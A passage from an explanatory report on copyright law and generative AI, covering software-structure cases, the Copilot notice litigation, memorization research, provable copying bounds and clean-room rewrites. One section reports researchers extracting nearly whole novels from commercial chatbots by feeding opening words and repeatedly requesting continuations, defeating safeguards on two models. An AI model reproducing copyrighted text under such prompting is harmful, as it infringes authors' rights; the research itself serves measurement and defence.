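The two sides would dispute the last row. A competitor would argue that a routine for deciding whom to telephone is a method of operation, which nobody can own, however inventive it is. The programmer would concede that anyone may group patients by temperament, and claim only the detailed arrangement of modules. *Altai* provides no formula for deciding between them, and Walker admitted that the limits of protection for a program's structure were "not completely clear". The more detailed and arbitrary the shared arrangement is, the stronger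 the programmer's case.

Suppose a developer trains a model on this program, and a user asks the model for a similar tool in another programming language. The output shares no names or lines with the original, but it has twelve modules that exchange the same information, and its version of the proud patient also waits two days before joining the forgetful. The output could well infringe, even though software that searches for matching lines would find nothing.

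Conversely, another user's output might contain the same `days_left` function, the same record fields and 200 identical lines of holiday calendar in a program that simply telephones people in alphabetical order. A search for matching lines would flag much of the output, but the filter would remove every match.

The comment at the top of the code, "The forgetful first, the proud last", is too short to support much of a claim on its own. But if it turned up in a generated program, it would be strong evidence of copying in fact, much like the grace note in "My Sweet Lord". The programmer could then argue more easily that the arrangement of the queues was copied too.

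### Reusing an interface

Programmers sometimes have to use the same names as an earlier program. Many programs offer an interface, a set of named commands through which other software can use them. In Java, each command has declaring code, which names it and specifies its inputs and outputs, and implementing code, which carries it out. When Google built Android, it wanted Java programmers to be able to use the commands they already knew, so it copied about 11,500 lines of declaring code but wrote most of the implementing code itself. Oracle, which owned the copyright in Java, sued.

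In 2014, the Federal Circuit held that copyright protected Java's declaring code because its creators could have chosen other names and organised them differently. The court considered only the constraints on the first programmer, so Google's later wish for compatibility did not affect whether the code was protected.

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the declaring code was copyrightable and held, by six votes to two, that Google's use was fair. The majority thought that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most programs, and that much of its value comes from the time programmers have spent learning it. Google had used the code to build a new smartphone platform, and had copied 0.4% of the Java interface so that programmers could apply their existing skills. In dissent, Justice Thomas argued that the majority should have decided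 first whether the code was protected, and that the statute clearly protected it.

So nobody knows whether an interface is copyrightable, and the fair-use ruling depends on the facts of Google's case. Suppose hundreds of pharmacies have written add-ons that use the commands `days_left` and `call_list`. A competitor has a model write a replacement program with the same commands, so that the add-ons still work. The competitor's need for compatibility is as real as Google's was, but Google took Java's commands into a new environment, whereas the competitor would be selling a substitute to the same pharmacies. That makes a fair-use defence harder. The ruling also gives no general permission to copy the code that implements the commands.

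### Code that works only with another program

Generated code is often a small addition, such as a plug-in, that would be useless without the large existing program it extends. In its long dispute with Rimini Street, a company that supports users of Oracle's software, Oracle argued that such additions are derivative works.

Businesses use Oracle's PeopleSoft software for payroll and similar tasks. Rimini writes updates for it, for instance when tax law changes. Rimini says thousands of its files contain none of Oracle's code, but the trial judge held that they infringed because they worked only with PeopleSoft.

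The Ninth Circuit set that holding aside in December 2024, in *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc* (Bumatay, 2024). It applied the rule that a derivative work must incorporate some of the original's expression, as all the statute's examples do. A program can incorporate expression literally, by repeating code, or nonliterally, by taking protected elements such as structure. A program is not a derivative work merely because it works with another program, even if it works with nothing else.

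Two disputes over video games show the difference. One company sold extra levels for *Duke Nukem 3D* that contained none of the game's pictures and only specified which of them to display. The levels were still derivative works, because they continued the game's story with its setting and characters. The Game Genie fitted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console and changed a byte of the data passing between them. It was useful only with Nintendo's games, but it contained nothing from them and was not a derivative work.

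The trial judge had found that some of Rimini's files contained code copied from Oracle, and Rimini did not challenge that finding on appeal. Bumatay declined to say which nonliteral parts of PeopleSoft copyright protects, because neither side had briefed the point.

The decision matters to open-source programmers because some of them use a copyleft licence, such as the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a derivative work to do so on the same terms. *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software* (2025) explains that people who interpret these licences rely heavily on the idea that integrating code creates a derivative work. In the Ninth Circuit, at least, a generated plug-in is not a derivative work merely because it runs only with a GPL program. But the licence would matter if the model reproduced substantial protected parts of that program in the plug-in.

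Bumatay also quoted an earlier warning that the words "based upon", read alone, would make the definition "hopelessly overbroad". That warning counts against the every-output theory for code as well as prose.

### Copilot and the missing licence notices

The best-known lawsuit over generated code has not involved any of these comparisons. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source software. GitHub and OpenAI developed Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and trained it on billions of lines, including all the public projects on GitHub. Many of those projects have licences that allow reuse only if any copy includes the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence.

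In 2022, a group of anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost verbatim and left out the accompanying notices. They relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It protects "copyright management information", such as the author's name and the licence terms. Nobody may intentionally remove or alter this information without authority, or distribute copies of a work knowing that somebody has removed it. The defendant must also have known, or had reason to know, that this would help someone infringe or hide an infringement. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation, so total damages could be enormous for a tool with millions of users.

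The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the section 1202(b) claim in 2024. He noted that the programmers had not identified a "single example" of Copilot producing an identical copy of any work (Law360, *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*). Under this "identicality" requirement, the work that lacks the copyright management information must be identical to the original (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). Tigar let the programmers appeal on this point before the rest of the case ended.

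In *Doe 1 Appellant Brief April 9 2025* (2025), the programmers argued that nothing in the statute's text, context or purpose requires an identical copy. STM, an association of academic publishers, supported them, saying that the requirement conflicts with the statute's plain language and with international treaties. Another, practical objection is that a copyist could defeat a strict version of the rule by changing a single character.

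Technology companies worried about the opposite result. Their trade association told the court that a ban on removing notices should not become a duty to add them to every new work that resembles an old one (CCIA, *Doe v. Github*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, took the same side. *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the eventual ruling a win for internet users and programmers.

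That ruling came on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) accepted that the programmers faced a substantial risk of injury and so had standing to sue. But he affirmed the dismissal, focusing on the word "remove". The programmers had themselves described Copilot as a system that predicts code from statistical patterns. Miller held that, on that account, Copilot does not remove information from a copy of an existing work, because it creates "new works that never contained that information".

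This fits the ordinary meaning of "remove". Someone who writes out a poem from memory and omits the poet's name has not removed the name from anything. It is harder to reconcile with the complaint, which included outputs that were "essentially verbatim" copies of the programmers' code. If a model repeats a long function exactly, the output may be a reproduction under ordinary infringement law but a new work under section 1202(b).

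### What the *GitHub* ruling leaves open

The programmers also argued that the companies removed the notices when preparing the code for training. This "input" theory avoids the difficulty with Copilot's outputs, because a developer who strips the licence from a downloaded file has removed it from an actual copy. The court declined to consider the theory because the programmers had not properly preserved it for the appeal. Another plaintiff could still raise it in time, but would have to prove that the developer acted intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would assist infringement.

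The ruling also does not make generated code immune from section 1202(b). CCIA, which was on the winning side, accepts that close similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. Coding agents are a likely source of such claims because an agent can open a licensed file, copy a function into a user's project and leave out the notice at the top. Miller's reasoning would not obviously protect that, because the agent is working from an existing copy.

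The court had no ordinary infringement claim to decide, since the only other claims left in the case are two for breach of contract. A programmer whose code Copilot reproduced could still sue for infringement, and a court would then have to filter and compare the two programs.

Music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics have included a claim under section 1202(b). One day after the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Doe v. GitHub*, Anthropic cited the decision to the judge as a reason to reject that claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-October. The publishers also allege that Anthropic infringed the copyright in 499 lyrics by copying them in training and in Claude's output, and *Doe v. GitHub* gives Anthropic no defense to that claim.

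## How often do models reproduce their training data, and can the chance be bounded?

Some plaintiffs suing AI developers have filed dozens of copied outputs, and others have filed none. How easily a plaintiff can find such examples is disputed. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books, but one had memorized a few books almost completely. The paper found that both sides in these lawsuits describe language models too simply. Authors who sue tend to describe a model as a giant copying machine, while developers say that it holds only statistical correlations and that a reproduced passage is a rare bug.

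### Measuring memorization

In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of text from the training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) uses the term "discoverably memorized" for text that the model reproduces this way.

Older versions of the test take the model's most likely continuation, so they give a yes-or-no answer. In normal use, though, software picks at random among likely tokens, so the same prompt can produce a copy one time and different text the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its 50 tokens. The result is usually tiny. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers count a passage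 as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

To check that a model couldn't pass this test by luck, they tried it on text the model had not seen. They ran Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, on books from the sample, and Meta's Llama models on books published after those models were trained. Almost nothing passed except copyright notices and famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which appear all over the web. In one novel from 2025, the most likely exact match outside the copyright notice had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

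A test for exact copies misses a copy with one word changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of continuations that differ from the original by only a few tokens. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model produced the exact text about 14% of the time, and adding the probabilities of two near-copies raised the total to 36%. When near-copies were counted, the share of Wikipedia passages that could be extracted from the open model OLMo 2 32B rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

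### Why models memorize some texts

Repeated training on the same text is the best-established cause of verbatim reproduction. *FictionalQA* (2025) used invented documents that no model could have seen before. Models trained repeatedly on some of these learned to reproduce the endings word for word, but they could complete almost none of the documents held out of training.

Larger models also generally memorize more, and *ParaPO* (2025) adds that memorization is stronger in factual tasks than in reasoning tasks. But models of similar size can differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while similarly sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models also tended to memorize more than older ones of the same size. Developers' choices, such as how thoroughly they remove duplicates from the training data, evidently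 make a large difference.

It is less clear whether models are more likely to memorize distinctive text. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025), the code that models memorized was more often frequent or simple, and licence texts were a common example. The models also reproduced some unique snippets, but mostly only approximately. Distinctive text matters more as proof of copying, as with the odd comment in the pharmacy program.

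### What deliberate extraction can recover

The 200 books in the 2025 study came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books on which several developers trained their models. The researchers chose 100 at random and picked the other 100 to include famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested each book in overlapping passages, each starting ten characters after the last, and measured how much of the book fell within at least one passage they could extract.

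Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. About 43% of *Harry Potter* was in passages that the model would continue exactly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the memorized share was below 0.4% on every model and threshold. Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*.

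An average rate is therefore weak evidence for or against any one author's claim. Cooper and colleagues conclude that claims about memorization are badly suited to class actions, because the extent of memorization differs from book to book, even for the same author. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff in *Kadrey*. The experts in that case recovered only short fragments of the plaintiffs' books, which is consistent with the study because its main test recovers only about 38 words at a time.

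High coverage doesn't mean that anyone can read the book through the model, because the test supplies the true text before each passage. A reader would need half the book to obtain the other half. The researchers therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from a single prompt, "Mr. and Mrs. D", feeding the model's own output back to it. Their program inserted the chapter headings, and the model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. This was an extreme case, on a model whose weights anyone can download and run with any settings.

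Companies that sell access to a chatbot can add safeguards. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied a few opening words of a book, asked the model to continue, and kept asking. They counted only near-exact runs of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their best results for *Harry Potter*:

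| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to defeat safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the models. The experiments covered eleven books still in copyright. Most recovered 10% of the book or less, but those on Claude recovered almost the whole text of two of them. All four models are now old, and Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot by the end of November 2025.

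Judge Alsup had accepted in *Bartz* that filters kept infringing text from reaching users, but determined researchers could evidently get around the safeguards on one Claude model. Their success doesn't show that ordinary users received copies of novels.

### How much models copy in ordinary use

The most useful figures on ordinary prose come from *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave chatbots thousands of harmless requests, such as for a satire about bad coffee or a tutorial on setting up a web server. They then searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches to the answers, using it as a stand-in for the training data, which the developers had not disclosed.

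Roughly 8% to 15% of the generated text was in strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. But 50 characters is only about eight or nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. At that rate, a person who requests 20 texts a day would receive a 1,000-character match about once every 500 days, and a company that generates a million texts would receive about 100. Some of these would match text that nobody owns. The search must also have missed some copying, because the web collection stopped in March 2022.

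Chatbots' explanatory texts overlapped with the web at least three times as much as their creative texts. Their news stories about events before the end of a model's training overlapped almost twice as much as stories about later events, which suggests that memorization explains part of the overlap. The median overlap was zero for people writing on comparable tasks, although some film reviewers had plagiarised whole reviews. Asking a chatbot to be creative reduced the average overlap but did not prevent occasional long copies.

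OpenAI's expert reported a far lower rate in the newspaper cases, but counted only copies of the suing publishers' works, while Aerni and colleagues counted matches with anything on the web.

Newer evidence about code is less reassuring. In *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Meta and elsewhere described how 186 public software projects behave. Thirteen models then had to build each project from its description alone, without internet access or any instruction to copy. The researchers measured what share of all runs of 12 consecutive tokens in each generated program also appeared in the original project.

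For Claude Fable 5, the share exceeded half on 30 of the 186 projects and three-quarters on 13, and it reached 98% on one. Two other Claude models had similar results. But for eight of the thirteen models, the share never exceeded half, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol it never exceeded 15%, although Sol completed nearly as many projects as Fable 5. So the tasks did not force the models to use the original code, which matters because *Altai* excludes code that a program's function dictates.

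These percentages measure how much of the generated program matches the original, so they are not infringement rates. Under *Altai*, courts assess how important the copied part is to the original as a whole. The generated programs were usually much shorter than the originals, so a program could match almost completely and still contain only a small part of the earlier one. Some matching runs would also be standard code that nobody can own. Each description closely followed an existing project, which may make a model more likely to reproduce that project than a request for something new would.

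### Copying that a text search misses

A generated story can copy a novel's plot and characters in fresh wording. *CopyBench* (2024) measures this by identifying twenty significant events in a human-written summary of a book and checking how many appear in a model's story. It also checks for the book's characters, ignoring any that the prompt named. This method is closer to Judge Stein's reasoning about *A Game of Thrones* than a search for matching sentences. However, a count of shared events can't distinguish an original plot from the stock events of a genre.

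In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for generated functions that behave like the training code but are written differently. (A function is a named piece of a program that does one job.) They chose functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, and gave each model the function's opening line and the code before it. An AI agent then ran the original and generated versions on about ten inputs and compared the results.

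The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if three things were true:

- The two versions behaved the same way on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Their wording was not close.
- A similar model that had not had the same training on that code failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met this standard, depending on the model and programming language. In one example, a model reproduced values that the original programmer had set for particular cities, but in completely reorganised code. On the largest model, a text search missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour the researchers had flagged. Functions with many differently worded equivalents in the training data were more likely to be reproduced this way, so removing only textual duplicates would not prevent it.

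Two programs can behave identically without sharing anything that copyright protects, so the 3.4% figure is an even worse estimate of infringement than a count of matching text would be. The figure might matter more to a company that trained a model on its own confidential code and wanted to keep the logic secret.

### Near access-freeness

Some computer scientists have tried to guarantee in advance that a model will seldom copy. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, start from the idea that a model which never saw a work could reproduce it only by accident. They call such a model "safe" and require the model in use to stay close to it. A model is near access-free if, for every prompt x and every possible set of outputs E,

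p(E|x) ≤ 2^k · safe(E|x)

Here p(E|x) is the chance that the model's answer to x falls in E, and safe(E|x) is the same chance for the safe model. Each copyrighted work has its own safe model, and the condition must hold for all of them. The limit on how far the two models may differ is k, measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the permitted chance.

Let E be the set of outputs substantially similar to the opening chapter of the novel about the village pharmacist. Suppose the safe model produces an output in E once in a trillion attempts, a probability of 10^-12. With k = 10, the model in use can do so at most 1,024 times as often, or about once in a billion attempts. With k = 40, the multiplier is about 1.1 trillion, which puts the limit above 1. The guarantee then rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1.

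The guarantee also gives no protection if the user pastes the chapter into the prompt and asks for it back, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, since a word processor would do the same.

To build a near access-free model, they divide the training data into two parts and train one model on each. If the novel is in only one part, the other model is safe for it. For each possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities. These minimums add up to less than 1, so they divide each by the total, a step called renormalising. Suppose the first model has memorized a passage from the novel:

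| Output | Model that saw the novel | Model that did not | Lower of the two | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0099 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.9901 |

The minimums add up to 0.101, and dividing 0.001 by 0.101 gives about 0.0099. The chance of producing the passage has therefore fallen from 90% to about 1%, roughly ten times the safe model's 0.1%, and k is about 3.3 bits. For a long passage, the safe model's chance would be closer to 10^-12, and the combined model's would be about 10^-11.

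The table simplifies real text by treating "everything else" as one output. Two real models would spread that probability over many texts and often give the same text different probabilities. If their minimums for all these texts added up to only 0.01, the passage would have about a 9% chance of being produced. The method works best when the two models give similar probabilities to nearly everything except what each has memorized.

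This protection also depends on only one of the models having been trained on the work. If both had memorized the passage and gave it a probability of 0.9, the minimum would be 0.9 and the combined model would offer no protection. Developers can divide the data into more parts to allow for a few copies, but they must still find every copy, including quotations in reviews and fan sites. The assumption is therefore least realistic for books like *Harry Potter*, which models memorize most.

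Calculating a minimum over every possible text is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues offer another version, in which the developer trains an ordinary model on all the data and has it generate an answer. If the answer is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be under either of the two smaller models, the software discards it and tries again. Discarding half of all answers adds one bit to the bound. A more recent method, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), limits how far the model may depart from a safe one at each token.

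### How a near access-free model can still copy

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still reproduce its training data word for word.

One reason is that the limit applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, while the model in use answers prompt number 1 with the first binary digit of the pharmacist novel, prompt number 2 with the second, and so on. The model in use always gives the right digit and the safe model gives it half the time, so the ratio is 2 and k is only 1 for every prompt. But a user who keeps going through the prompts will eventually have the whole novel.

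The other weakness affects the method of taking minimums and needs only one prompt. A training procedure could produce a model that stores every book under a description of its ideas and returns the book whenever a prompt matches that description. Given the prompt "a village pharmacist receives prescriptions dated a week ahead", the model that saw the novel gives it a probability of one and every other text a probability of zero. The other model gives the novel a probability of, say, one in a million. The minimum is then one in a million for the novel and zero for everything else, so after renormalising, the combined model always outputs the novel.

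The theorem still holds, because k can vary between prompts. For this prompt, k is about 20 bits, which is enough to raise a one-in-a-million probability to roughly 1. But the user supplied only an idea and received the whole book.

Cohen calls training "tainted" if a user who knows only the ideas of a work can almost always get the model to reproduce something from its training data. The term describes what a model can do and doesn't imply that its outputs infringe. Both counterexamples are also contrived, since no developer would build a chatbot that outputs a novel one binary digit at a time. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice, and objects only to treating it as proof of copyright protection.

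### Cohen's clean-room guarantee

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, including long conversations and later editing. It protects "blameless" users, defined by a thought experiment. Suppose the developer had removed a copyrighted work from the training data, along with everything that stems from it, such as translations and excerpts, and retrained the model. The user does exactly what they would have done with the real model. The user is blameless at level β, a small number, if, whichever work was removed, their chance of producing something substantially similar to that work, or to any other copyrighted work to which the remaining data gives no access, is at most β.

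A training method provides clean-room protection if every blameless user has at most a small chance, κ, of copying any copyrighted work with the real model. A user is blameless if they would be unlikely to copy a work when using a clean model, which is one trained without that work. Someone who pastes in a chapter and asks for a light paraphrase is not blameless, because they would have copied it even with the clean model.

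Differential privacy is a way of training, usually by adding random noise, that limits how much any single item in the data can affect the result. If one item is added or removed, the probability of any outcome becomes at most e^ε times what it was, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

The guarantee works only if the data is "golden", meaning that no more than one item stems from any copyrighted work. Taking out the pharmacist novel then means taking out one item, so a blameless user's chance of copying it is at most e^ε · β + δ. If the data gives access to N copyrighted works, the chances for all of them add up to at most N times that amount. Works outside the data contribute another β at most. The total is

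κ = (e^ε · N + 1)β + Nδ

The multiplier grows exponentially with the number of copies a developer overlooks. At ε = 5, one item can raise the chance of copying by a factor of up to about 148, but three items containing the same passage could raise it by a factor of up to e^15, which is more than three million.

Even with perfect data, the formula requires a very small β. Cohen imagines Stephen King, who would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of copying in his next bestseller, and someone writing a wedding toast, who would accept one in ten. With ε = 5, 200,000 copyrighted works and δ = 0, King needs a β of about 3 × 10^-17 and the toast writer about 3 × 10^-9. The paper gives 10^-15 and 10^-6, which are larger than its own formula allows. Cohen guesses that a careful person could achieve a β between 10^-6 and 10^-9. By that guess, the toast writer could just about use the model within the accepted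 risk, but King could not.

A smaller dataset lowers the bound. With 10,000 works and a β of 10^-9, the bound is about 0.15%, or one in 670. The true risk is probably much lower, because the formula adds up the risks from all 10,000 works, and most of them are unrelated to what the user is writing.

Cohen thinks assembling enough golden data to train a large model from scratch is hopeless, but that collecting tens of thousands of items may be feasible and could be enough to adapt an existing model. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits having no good argument that people can avoid being unduly influenced by works they know, other than observing that most of us do so every day.

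Critics also point out that differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one item, including facts and ideas that copyright doesn't protect. Cohen agrees that copyright can't be reduced to privacy, and offers the theorem only as a sufficient condition for avoiding copying.

### Why a bound can't settle substantial similarity

Both guarantees limit the chance of an output that is "substantially similar" to a work, but neither defines that term. Cohen leaves the test unspecified. The theorem holds even for a definition under which only an exact copy counts as similar, so it can't help a judge choose between that definition and a broader one.

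The choice of what to include in E also changes the numbers. A model that has never seen the pharmacist novel has practically no chance of producing its first chapter word for word, but it might well produce a story about prescriptions from the future, perhaps once in a thousand requests for a strange tale about a chemist's shop. The chance of a detailed retelling of the plot is somewhere in between. Someone has to decide which of these outputs belong in E before calculating safe(E|x) or β. Stein left that question open when he declined to rule on the shorter summaries.

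A low probability of copying would not excuse a particular output that copies. A model that copies once in a billion answers can be expected to produce about one copy if people use it a billion times. If a novelist finds that output copies their work and sues, the court will compare the two texts in the usual way.

A bound could be more useful in a dispute about copying in fact. If a model that had never seen the novel would produce the same story just as often, the resemblance is weak evidence that the story came from the novel. Vyas and colleagues say it is an open question whether courts will accept this reasoning. The novelist could also reasonably reply that the calculation assumes the developer found every copy of the book, and that a long exact match would suggest the developer missed some.

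## What does a clean room prove, and can a trained model work in one?

Software companies have long kept the original program away from the people writing a new one, so that they could show their programmers had not copied it. A company that uses a language model as its programmer can follow most of the same steps, but the original may already have been in the model's training data.

### Two teams and a specification

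A clean room divides the work between two teams. The "dirty" team runs the original program, reads its manuals, and reads its source code or decompiles its object code, then writes a specification of what the program does. A lawyer usually checks that the specification contains none of the original's protected expression, as Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* explains. The "clean" team writes a new program from the specification. Its programmers have never seen the original's source code and, ideally, have never seen any other part of the original.

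IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) recommends that both teams and a monitor sign agreements to follow written procedures. The company may need this paperwork years later to prove who saw what. A clean-room rewrite used to take months or years of engineering, according to the law firm Reed Smith, so accepting the owner's licence terms was usually cheaper.

The best-known clean rooms produced clones of the BIOS in IBM's personal computer. Compaq had one team work out a specification and another build from it. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) dates the project to 1982. IBM had printed the BIOS source code in a technical manual, so a rival's programmers could easily have read it. Reading it was dangerous because, as George Harrison's case shows, someone who has forgotten the original can still infringe by copying it.

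### Evidence of independent creation

A clean room produces evidence of independent creation, though copyright law doesn't require one. Owens (1993), in *Software Reverse Engineering and Cleanrooming, When Is It Infringement?*, says that companies use clean rooms to make copying harder for the copyright owner to prove. If the owner argues that the company had access to the original program, the company can answer that the people who wrote the new one saw only the specification.

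A company without that answer can still win, as Connectix did even though its engineers had disassembled parts of Sony's BIOS. In *E.F. Johnson v. Uniden* (1985), which Owens describes, Uniden had disassembled a rival's radio software to make compatible radios. The judge accepted that studying a competitor's code was standard practice. Uniden would have faced no infringement claim had it taken only the general outline and written the detailed code "through its own imagination, creativity, and independent thought". It lost because its program repeated the rival's code, including errors and instructions that served no purpose.

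Those useless instructions are a good test of a clean room. A description of what a program does need not mention them, so if they appear in the new program, information other than the original's function got into the clean room. Owens advises software owners to hide a few in their code for this purpose.

Willison reports that Dan Blanchard, who used a model to rewrite a Python library he had maintained for years, called the clean room "a means to an end, not the end itself". That is legally correct, but a company that skips the clean room gives up its best evidence of how it wrote the program and has to rely much more on the program itself.

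### Altai's improvised clean room

Computer Associates sued Altai in August 1988 over the ADAPTER code that Claude Arney had copied into Altai's program OSCAR. James Williams, who had recruited Arney, asked him which parts were copied. Arney identified them by comparing OSCAR with the ADAPTER code, which Williams did not look at.

Altai then locked the code away and kept Arney out of the rewrite. It divided the work among its eight other programmers, none of whom had worked on OSCAR. They could not see the old version or talk to Arney. Williams gave them brief descriptions of the operating-system services the program needed, working mainly from an older Altai product that did not use OSCAR. The programmers finished in November 1988, after about six work-months of labor.

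The weak point was Williams, who had gone through the copied sections with Arney before writing instructions for everyone else. Computer Associates argued that ADAPTER had reached the new program through those conversations. In his 1991 trial ruling, Judge Pratt declined to resolve this. He assumed that Altai had access to ADAPTER, and found that the programmers had acted in good faith and had not used it. He wrote that in a copyright case the court should look "not so much to the rewriting process, itself, but to the result".

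The court's expert, Randall Davis, weighted each kind of similarity by importance, giving 1,000 points to code, 100 each to parameter lists and macros, 1 to the list of services, and 0 to the organisation chart. The rewritten code had practically nothing in common with ADAPTER. Davis could not tell whether Altai had copied the parameter lists and macros to any significant extent, which hurt Computer Associates because the copyright owner has the burden of proof. A defendant with an imperfect clean room can therefore lose its argument about access and still win the case.

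The appeals court made the same assumption about access. The rewrite was less useful against the trade-secret claim. Walker pointed out that Altai did the rewrite after learning of Arney's theft from the lawsuit, so it might be liable for knowingly using stolen secrets in the new version. A stricter clean room might not have helped, since a specification that describes how something works is likely to contain trade secrets. Reed Smith adds that a clean room is no defence to a patent claim.

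### NEC's clean room as an experiment

In *NEC v. Intel*, the clean-room program was more useful as evidence than as a product. Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors contained microcode, an internal program that directs the chip's circuits as they carry out each instruction. NEC sold compatible chips, the V20 and V30, with its own microcode. Hiroaki Kaneko, one of the engineers who worked on NEC's microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's. According to *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023), the two versions differed in many ways but handled a hardware bug and certain errors similarly.

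NEC's lawyers feared they would lose and have to withdraw the chips. In August 1986 they had Gary Davidian, an engineer with no exposure to Intel's designs, write replacement microcode. He received specifications, software that imitated the NEC chip, and tests the microcode had to pass. He was given six months and finished in 15 days.

The new microcode also resembled Intel's, so NEC argued that the hardware made the similarities unavoidable. Tech Monitor reported at the time that Intel saw significant differences. In February 1989 Judge William Gray ruled for NEC, calling Davidian's work "compelling evidence", and NEC could keep selling the chips with its existing microcode. Gray also held that Intel had forfeited its copyright because licensees had sold chips without a copyright notice, so Intel did not lose only because he found no infringement.

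Davidian's work could not change the fact that Kaneko had not worked in a clean room, but it helped NEC show that there were few ways to write the code. Gray (1989), in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, put the burden of showing this on the alleged infringer, in the part of the ruling on whether microcode can be copyrighted at all. If nine out of ten engineers who had never seen Intel's microcode would handle the bug the same way Kaneko did, his solution is hardly evidence of copying, but the evidence gets stronger as that share falls.

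One clean version isn't enough to measure that rate. Davidian also regularly sent questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo, and answers from people who know the original can also pass on choices made in it to a clean programmer.

### What a specification can carry

Suppose a rival wants to replace the program that telephones pharmacy patients who are running out of tablets. Its dirty team might write this:

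> Telephone every patient who has less than a week's supply left. Read patient records in the national prescription service's format. If a patient does not answer, try again later.

Or it might write this:

> Put patients in four queues: forgetful, anxious, busy and proud. If a busy patient does not answer, move them to the anxious queue. Leave a proud patient for two days, then move them to the forgetful queue. Divide the work among the following twelve modules.

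A programmer who followed the second version would reproduce the arrangement that was probably protected, even without seeing any of the original code. The owner could prove access through the specification, and the clean-room records would only show how the copying happened.

A reviewer should certainly delete the list of modules. The queue rules are harder to judge, because a customer who wants an exact replacement will want them, and the two sides would dispute whether they are a method of operation or the programmer's expression. The rival could leave the rules out and accept a program that behaves differently, or keep them and accept some risk. Tests, sample data and error messages need the same scrutiny, because the original programmers may have written those as well.

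A model can write a specification in minutes, but it may well describe the source code file by file and so carry the program's structure into the specification.

Clean-room rewriting works for software because anyone may reproduce a program's function. A specification detailed enough to rebuild the novel about the village pharmacist would have to describe its characters and the order of events. Under Judge Stein's reasoning, a jury could find that the specification itself infringed.

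### Does training break the separation?

Digital Law Online says that programmers who haven't seen the original "cannot be copying it, even unconsciously". That argument doesn't cover a model trained on the original, and models have very likely been trained on popular open-source code. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, writes that the training data for Anthropic's Claude "surely included" every earlier version of the library Blanchard rewrote. Willison and Reed Smith both ask whether a model with that history can serve as the clean team, and both leave the question open. Under the traditional definition, it can't, because the clean team is supposed to have had no access to the original.

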